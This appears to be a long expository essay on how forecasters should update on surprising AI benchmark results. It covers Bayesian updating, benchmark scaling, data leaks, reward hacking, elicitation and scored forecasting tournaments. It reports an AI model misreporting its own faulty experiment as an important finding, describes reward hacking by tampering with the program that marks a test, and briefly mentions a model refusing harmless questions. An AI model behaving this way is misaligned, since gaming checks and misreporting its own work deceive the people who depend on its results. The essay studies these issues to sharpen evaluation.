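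An observer who is unsure whether a result is real can still update in part. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* credits Richard Jeffrey with extending Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence in 1965. The observer works out what they would believe if the event had happened and if it hadn't, then averages the two, weighting each by how likely it is. The woman who gave an AI system a 9.5% chance of solving an open problem should be 84% sure that it did after a report with a 2% false-report rate. Her credence in automated research projects should then rise from 0.30 to 0.57, rather than to the 0.63 she would reach if she were certain the system had passed.

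### Whether the forecaster's whole model was wrong

Once the checks have settled that the event happened, the forecaster has to decide whether he was unlucky or mistaken. Suppose he has a detailed model of how AI is progressing, trusts it 95%, and calculates from it that a certain pass has a probability of 0.001. He puts the other 5% on "my picture of the field is wrong", and in that case he would give the pass a probability of 0.2. His overall forecast is

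0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00095 + 0.01 = 0.01095

or about 1.1%. Most of that figure comes from the chance that he is wrong about the field, and very little from the model he believes in. If the pass happens, the probability that his picture was wrong becomes 0.01/0.01095, or 91%. His trust in the old model falls from 95% to 9%.

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) criticises the common assumption that it is safe to leave a theory with a tiny prior out of the calculation. If this forecaster had left out his 5% hypothesis, he would have called the pass a fluke, kept all his trust in the model and again given the next such pass a probability of 0.001. He would have been in the same position as Lindley's first scientist after the hundred 0s.

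The pass has already happened, so he only has to revise his trust in the model and every other forecast he based on it. The table shows three of these forecasts, with invented probabilities, on the assumption that once he knows which picture is right, the pass gives him no further evidence about the other events.

| Forecast | If the old model is right | If his picture is wrong | Before the pass | After the pass |
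|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a second test of the same kind within a year | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| People working without AI solve the next famous open problem | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| A robot wires a new house within a year | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first forecast rises about seventeenfold and the second falls by 35 points, although he has learned nothing directly about either event. The third doesn't change because he gives it the same probability in both cases. Someone who accepts the pass without changing any of their other forecasts is treating it as a fluke, and with these figures the probability of a fluke is only 9%.

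The calculation also depends on how reliable the report is. With a 2% false-report rate, the forecaster should at first assign a 64% probability to the report being false, 33% to his picture being wrong, and 3% to his picture being right and something unlikely having happened. If a better check cuts the false-report rate to 0.01%, the probability that his picture is wrong rises to just over 90%. A forecaster who doubts the first report and changes his mind completely after the checks may therefore have reasoned correctly both times.

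### Model checking instead of Bayes' rule

"My picture of the field is wrong" is a catch-all, a hypothesis that covers everything a person has not specifically considered. Some philosophers think a rational person should always keep one and update its probability by Bayes' rule (conditionalising), as with any other hypothesis. Others think that after a very surprising result, people should instead test the model itself and then think of new models.

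Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argued that science needs two kinds of inference. In estimation, a researcher assumes a model and uses Bayes' rule to find its unknown quantities. In criticism, the researcher asks whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. Before seeing the data, they calculate how probable the model makes each possible result. Afterward, they add up the probabilities of all results that were no more probable than the actual one. A very small total is a reason to doubt the model.

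Box's example has ten trials and a prior that centres on a 20% success rate, with about as much weight as twenty earlier trials. Three successes give a total of 0.42, which is no cause for concern, but eight give 0.0013. After eight successes, Bayes' rule alone would move the average estimate to 40%, far from both the 20% the researcher expected and the 80% that occurred, and the calculation would not show that anything was wrong. Someone who expected an AI system to solve two problems out of ten and saw it solve eight would have the same difficulty. Settling on an estimate between the expectation and the result is a poor response if the more likely explanation is that the test was faulty or the original expectation had no basis.

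A Bayesian could reply that the researcher should compare several rival models. Box answers with an example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain. But suppose the data make a fourth model, which nobody has considered, a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including it would have reduced the third model's probability to about 0.001. The original comparison ranked the three models correctly but did not show that all of them were bad.

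Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, agree with Box. They point out that when every model on the list is false, updating tends to favour the models that come closest to the data, which may still be seriously wrong about what the researcher wants to know. They also note that scientists can see that a theory is in trouble before they have a replacement. At the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew from anomalies such as Mercury's orbit that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, but they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

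Gelman and his colleagues fitted a model of American voting in which income had the same effect on people's votes in every state. When they plotted the model against survey results, it didn't fit. They then let the effect vary between states and found that rich and poor people voted much more differently in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They used Bayes' rule to fit each model, but they found the error by looking at graphs, and never calculated the probability that either model was true.

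Lindley had already replied to an earlier paper by Box, *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He argued that every set of data is unusual in some respect, so an improbable result counts against a model only if there is a reasonable alternative. He compared two sequences that are equally improbable as tosses of a coin. One alternates between 0 and 1, and the other has a 1 in every prime-numbered place and a 0 in every composite one. A scientist who sees the first should doubt the coin, because it is easy to think of a process that alternates. Lindley thought no reasonable process would pick out the primes, so a scientist who sees the second can only conclude that something unusual has happened.

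Lindley's general point is sound, since a likelihood ratio always needs two hypotheses, but the primes are a bad example for him. A particular sequence of twenty tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and many people would give a higher probability to the possibility that somebody who knew the primes had arranged the digits. Lindley overlooked this alternative, much as Box's researcher overlooked the fourth model. He does accept that the first sign of a bad model will usually come from informal work such as plotting the errors, so he and Box differ less in practice than in theory.

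### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Steele and Stefánsson study what they call limited awareness, in which a person cannot consider a possibility because it hasn't occurred to them. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the landlord will raise the rent, and then realises that the landlord might sell. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among possibilities a person already has in mind, so it doesn't cover adding a new one.

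Some economists and philosophers have proposed a further rule, Reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. If the tenant thought a higher rent three times as probable as an unchanged one, and now gives a sale 20%, the higher rent should get 60% and the unchanged rent 20%. Steele and Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that rationality doesn't always require this. Even where the rule is reasonable, it doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility, which is the number that matters most to a forecaster facing an unforeseen result.

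A catch-all would avoid the problem, because the tenant would have had "something else happens" on her list from the start and would only be dividing it up. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can have a hypothesis covering all the other ways the world might be. They do allow a more modest version for people who expect surprises, which covers only the possibilities they suspect they have left out. For example, a policymaker might refuse to cool the planet with reflective particles because she suspects she has missed some possibilities, even if she would prefer to do it in every scenario she can describe.

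The most common objection is that a catch-all is too vague to have a likelihood. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster needed the probability of the pass if his picture was wrong, and he used 0.2. But a picture can be wrong in many ways, and some of them make the pass even less probable. His posterior for the catch-all would have been 96% if he had used 0.5, 51% if he had used 0.02, and 5%, unchanged from his prior, if he had used 0.001. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces versions of this objection through several decades of philosophy. Some of the critics conclude that scientists should compare only the theories they have formulated. That doesn't help the forecaster, who has to decide whether to look beyond those theories.

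De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. Suppose a man who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If he knows that the giver loves experimental literature, he has good reason to expect something else. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed likewise has reason to think that the true theory may be one nobody has formulated. De Canson adds that many ordinary hypotheses are just as hard to assess. If a physicist names two candidate theories to an outsider, the outsider has no better idea what evidence they predict than what evidence "neither" predicts. Banning everything that is hard to assess would rule out much of what Bayesians want to study.

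These examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior, but they are weaker evidence that it can have a reasonable likelihood. The fact that physical theories often fail doesn't establish how probable a particular instrument reading is if the present theory fails.

A long record removes part of this difficulty, because the forecaster doesn't need to know separately how often his model is wrong and how probable the event is when it is. Suppose that, of many comparable events to which his model gave one chance in a thousand, about eleven in a thousand happened. The model would lead him to expect only about one of those eleven, so when another such event occurs, there is about a 91% chance that the model was wrong. Scored tournaments can supply such records for AI, since they include real outcomes to which forecasters had given very low probabilities.

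The forecaster can't tell from the record what to forecast next. Suppose he gives his picture a 5% chance of being wrong, and gives a pass a 20% chance if it is wrong. The product is 1%, the same as if the two chances were 50% and 2%, and in both cases a pass should leave him at least 91% sure that his picture was wrong. But he should give a second pass an 18% chance in the first case and only 2% in the second. To choose between them, he has to replace the catch-all "my picture is wrong" with definite hypotheses, such as that AI systems are improving faster at everything, that they are improving faster only where a computer can check their answers, or that this problem was easier than it looked.

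Anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits a result they have already seen, so the pass alone is weak support for any of the three. The forecaster should work out what each implies about future tests. If AI is improving only where computers can check the answers, for instance, he should expect more proofs but no sudden progress in household robots.

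## What passing one test shows about other abilities

A pass on one test is evidence of another ability only if the two tend to go together. Suppose 90% of good accountants pass a certain exam and only 30% of bad ones do. A job candidate's pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that 90% of the AI systems that could do an accountant's job would pass the exam, but so would 80% of those that couldn't. For an AI system the ratio is about 1.1, so a pass is almost no evidence that it could do the job. The exam doesn't test skills such as reading a receipt, which people who know the tax rules nearly always have but an AI system may lack.

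Researchers can find out which abilities go together in AI systems by comparing many systems' scores on many tests.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the simplest possible assumption: each AI model has a single level of capability, C, and each benchmark has a single level of difficulty, D. They predict a model's score as

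score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, is large when the questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the differences between C and D matter, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The method can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link the tests they did take.

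The fit is fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for) was 0.71, and on those with more than 40 it was 0.81. But Ho and colleagues had already used these scores to fit the equation, and predicting new results is harder.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether a model's capability predicts its "time horizon", using data from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used single benchmarks instead. A few benchmarks predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would have. According to the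 fitted line, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long.

A broad average of test results is therefore usually a better guide to a new test than a single result. But test results are correlated partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children because both increase with age, but a ten-year-old's height reveals very little about whether she knows more words than her classmates. Someone who knows that a model is new has already accounted for much of the correlation, so they may learn little about its other abilities from one remarkable pass.

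The single number also predicts some benchmark scores poorly. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the companies optimise their models for different things.

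The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and newer models show a similar pattern on it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so anyone choosing a model for programming by its overall score would have chosen the wrong one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the same two models at 169 and 166 overall. Differences of two or three points between scores published at different times therefore mean little.

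### Why a fixed test saturates quickly

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, on a benchmark with a slope of 4, each year of progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(4 × 0.55), or about 9.

| Year | Capability of the best model | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
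| 1 | 0.90 | 1:81 | 1% | |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1:9 | 10% | 9 points |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1:1 | 50% | 40 points |
| 4 | 2.55 | 9:1 | 90% | 40 points |
| 5 | 3.10 | 81:1 | 99% | 9 points |

Capability grows by the same amount every year, but the score barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then barely moves again. The score s rises at a rate of α × s × (1 − s) per unit of capability, where α is the slope. The rate is highest at a score of 50% and about 25 times lower at 99%. With a slope of 8 instead of 4, the score would go from 10% to 90% in a single year. Someone who sees that jump may think there was a breakthrough, even though capability grew at the same pace as before.

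The start of the curve is the hardest part to forecast from, because a score of 1% or 2% gives little information about how close models are to the steep part. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. Experts looking at the same low scores could easily make the same mistake and call a test nearly impossible a year or two before models pass it. When that happens, they should revise their forecasts for similar tests. But to conclude that AI is speeding up in general, they would need evidence that scores on many benchmarks rose faster than the curves predicted.

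METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it avoids this problem. METR found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that the same data fit an S-curve at least as well. Its curve for 15 leading models was steepest in June 2025 and flattened afterwards. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair to METR, which had fitted the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon itself. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule out either shape.

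Later results are evidence against a slowdown that began in mid-2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the capabilities index in November 2026, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. If the relationship Ho and colleagues found between capability and time horizon still holds, even a steady rise on the index means exponential growth in time horizons.

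### Whether the measurements are comparable

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records could not support a forecast. He collected data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 to relate the computing power used in training to METR's time horizons, but only seven systems had both figures. Companies had not disclosed the computing power for most of the closed models, including all those from 2026 in his sample, and none of the 35 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had a METR horizon.

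METR replaced its first set of tasks with a revised version, which made older and newer results hard to combine. Costa compared seven systems that had results on both versions and found that when the horizon doubled on the old one, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting for this would see progress appear to speed up where the test changed.

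Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems. When he expressed scores as log odds, a gain on the old test went with an almost equal gain on the new one. In percentage points, the gain on the new test was about 31% larger. With so few systems, he could reliably detect only mismatches of about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% mismatch would take 23 to 31 systems with results on both tests.

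Much of the evidence also comes from one source. METR's revised time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. He calculates that this is about as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. Ho and colleagues also checked their capability scale on METR's tasks, so a flaw in those tasks could mislead people who think they are seeing separate evidence. Costa chose his systems for a particular analysis, so his percentages don't describe the whole field. But anyone who counts ten METR results as ten independent confirmations will update too far.

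### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether success on one easy task carries over to tasks that are nearly identical. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. The Google researchers who built it asked four people to solve each original without a calculator or other tools, and kept only the originals that at least three people solved. People answered the remaining originals correctly 91% of the time.

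The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all 16 answers right for 92% of families. If its errors were random, it would have done so for only about 70%. Its errors instead kept falling on the same few questions, and it nearly always solved a question on every try or on none. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

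A model that failed one question usually solved the others in the same family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to that question, and only 11 wrong answers to the other three combined. A tester who had tried only those three would have been confident that a model could solve the fourth, and would probably have been wrong.

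Visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Across 19 skills, the accuracy of people and models had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse at what people found easier. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects easy, but it was among the skills where the models were least accurate. A model's success on a logic exam therefore doesn't show that it can count the chairs in a photograph, though an employer could assume this of a person who did well on the exam.

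The benchmark overstates how often this matters because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Mollick (2026), who had used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". On *Humanity's First Exam*, the same model answered correctly on 93% of single tries. An experienced user may hardly ever run into the remaining errors, even though researchers who look for them can find plenty.

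### Ordinary work

Mollick thinks the remaining gaps lie inside larger tasks, and Epoch AI has looked for them in its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help.

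Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

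Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the capabilities index.

The test covers only a few tasks at one organisation, and those tasks change as AI improves. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that AI can do, the average score will understate how much of the original work AI has taken over.

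An earlier experiment shows that AI can match experts on a benchmark of job tasks and still fail at tasks from an actual job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher noted that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks. He then gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which usually takes him about two hours. The first agent struggled to copy the text. The second copied most of it but made up the footnotes.

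He also cites a METR finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for METR's main tasks, which are mostly software. At the top of that range, a five-hour horizon on the main tasks corresponds to three minutes on the screen tasks. Yet both horizons were doubling about twice a year. A surprising pass at programming was therefore a poor guide to how well a model could use a web page at the time, though progress in programming was a reasonable guide to how fast web page use was improving.

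### Leaks, faulty questions and training for the test

So far the tests have measured what they were meant to measure, but a system may also pass because the answers were in its training data. The woman in the earlier example has a credence of 0.30 in H, the claim that AI will run whole research projects within five years. She gave an AI system a 0.20 chance of solving a well-known open problem if H is true and 0.05 if H is false. Now she realises there is a 10% chance that somebody had already published a solution and that the system saw it in training. She assumes that in that case the system would produce the solution whether or not H is true.

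P(pass | H) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

P(pass | not H) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and a pass raises her credence to 0.45 instead of 0.63. A small chance of a leak matters this much because genuine solutions are rare too. After the pass, the probability that there was a leak rises from 10% to 54%, so her first step should be to search for an earlier solution. If the search lowers the probability of a leak, before counting the pass, to 1%, the ratio rises to about 3.5. A failure is the same evidence as before, since a system that had seen the solution would have passed.

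Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models that had not seen the human method achieved only 15% and 2% of its improvement. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. Their higher scores could reflect better research ability, memory of the method or both, so they are weak evidence that AI had become better at inventing things.

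Repeating a test with new material is one way to estimate the effect of earlier knowledge. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy game that players have discussed online for almost a decade. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games on the hardest setting, and 35% on the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's setting is easier, but top human players win about 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so Astra was further behind them in the original. If its skill had come mainly from reading about the original, it would more likely have been further behind in the sequel.

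Faulty questions can lower a score or make a high one suspicious. The research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, were probably wrong. If so, a system that knew all the correct answers would score only about 70% on those subjects. A score of 95% would be a sign that a system had seen the answer key or shared the question writers' mistakes.

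Such faults are common even when authors look for them. While building *Humanity's First Exam*, the researchers removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, because of problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight published benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

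Systems can also cheat by reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that marks it. Costa's record of changes to benchmarks includes cases of this. Reward hacking changes the likelihood ratio in much the same way as a leak, except that finding a loophole can take skill, while a leaked answer helps weak and strong systems alike. A pass by cheating may therefore be evidence of a real ability, although not the one the test was designed to measure.

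Training for a test has a subtler effect, because the system really does learn to do the tasks. Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a student to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Suppose a company trains its system heavily on problems like the woman's open problem, and this raises the chance of a solution to 0.50 if H is true and to 0.35 if it is false. The solution is genuine, but the likelihood ratio is now only 1.4, because the system has improved more at the test than at the rest of research.

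### Failures caused by the test conditions

A system can also fail a task it is able to do if the tester gives it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Researchers call this under-elicitation. It matters most when experts had expected a pass. The woman thought the system had a 1% chance of failing to copy figures into a spreadsheet if H is true and a 5% chance if H is false, so a failure would have lowered her credence in H from 0.30 to 0.08. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the tester's spreadsheet software is broken, which would make any system fail.

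P(failure | H) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

P(failure | not H) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

The likelihood ratio is now 0.75 instead of 0.2, so her credence falls only to 0.24. She should also be about 75% sure that the software was broken. For the open problem, allowing for the same 10% chance of a bad set-up makes almost no difference. A failure there would lower her credence to 0.27 either way, because she expected the AI to fail.

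A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right for 8% of question families with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, 37% with a small amount of reasoning, and 45% with a large amount. Anyone who tested it only with reasoning off would have badly underestimated it.

More reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high took Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. If the model fails to sort a list on the low setting, that is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than if it fails to count the objects in a picture, where extra reasoning would probably not have helped. Refusals can also lower a score without showing that a model lacks a skill. Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score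 fell from 67% to 63% because it sometimes declined to answer these harmless questions.

Testers often improve the tools and the model at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, but with stronger scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps). Some of the increase may come from abilities that earlier models already had but the first tests did not reveal.

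The software company MindStudio raises a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. OpenAI ran the model with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, then compared the result with those of older models tested without one. The score may fairly measure what Astra can do in normal use, but its lead over the older models overstates the progress if they would also have done better with the adapter.

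The researcher who tried to automate his own job spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and he acknowledged that others might get more out of the same systems. His failed attempts are good evidence of how useful AI was to him in February 2026, because he deliberately used it as he would on a normal working day. They are weaker evidence of what the systems could have done for someone with more time and practice.

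## Forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

A single result can't show how well people forecast AI, so several groups since 2021 have collected many forecasts and later compared them with what happened. The forecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated AI on some other questions, including how much it would speed up experienced programmers.

### The Hypermind contest

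In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters win money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. One was MATH, a set of competition problems created by Steinhardt's own research group. The others were a test of recognising actions in videos, a test of robustness (whether a system can still recognise pictures altered to fool it), and MMLU.

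When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%, about the level they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' pooled distribution. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while the robustness score fell somewhat short of the 70.4% they forecast.

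Hypermind's software capped how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, so some of their ranges were narrower than they wanted. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, later estimated a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no cap. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. The cap may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but it explains little of the MATH miss.

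The forecasters were also unlucky that the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A deadline one day earlier would have made their forecasts look much more accurate, though they would have been just as wrong about where MATH scores were heading.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He gave a 41% chance to a MATH score below the actual result of 69.6%, and a 66% chance to an MMLU score below the actual result. The pooled forecasts on Metaculus were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU had at one point been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

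He also checked the reasons he had published with his forecasts. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data as well. He had also overlooked that a new model might lack some advantage of the previous record holder. His two good forecasts show that someone who has just seen a score far above expectations can raise the next forecasts by about the right amount, though two forecasts can't establish that he was well calibrated.

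### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered more subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions and tried to persuade each other between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

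| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the figures are the chances forecasters gave AI of doing at least as well as it did, unbiased forecasters would average about 50%, not 100%, because results would beat their expectations half the time. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and superforecasters were much further below.

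The tournament's forecasts about climate technology were wrong in the other direction, overestimating progress. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They captured 0.01 million, so the experts' forecast was 60 times the actual amount.

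The domain experts in AI and those in climate technology were different people, but both expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the scored questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

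The evidence supports raising forecasts of AI benchmark scores, but it gives little reason to think that forecasters underestimate technology in general. Raising all forecasts of new technology would have made the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture even worse.

### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, after several years of surprising benchmark scores, the online publication AI Digest asked its readers to predict how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more optimistic about AI's abilities than most researchers.

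Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result.

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that included the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
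| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges included the result, which is almost exactly right. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the figure for that benchmark may be out of date. The medians were also close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. However, the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks a stronger model might have scored higher.

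Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a test of hacking. Epoch AI suspects, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote, that many didn't extrapolate the existing trend and also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. The second mistake is about what companies will publish rather than how fast AI improves, and either kind of mistake can make a forecast of published scores wrong.

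Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the top score stopped near 81%. The median respondent expected one model to solve more than 87% of the problems, which is the share that all the models Epoch AI had tested could solve together. Some respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers both points correct and doesn't know why the score stopped where it did.

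Experienced forecasters made the same kind of mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one member of its team had their worst result relative to other respondents on SWE-bench Verified, and two had theirs on RE-Bench. All three had predicted faster progress than occurred. The person who overestimated SWE-bench scores beat most respondents on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected.

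The revenue forecasts had the largest error, and only 58% of the ranges included the result. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling would have given only about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, so their error mostly came from underestimating growth, though a better starting figure would have made it smaller.

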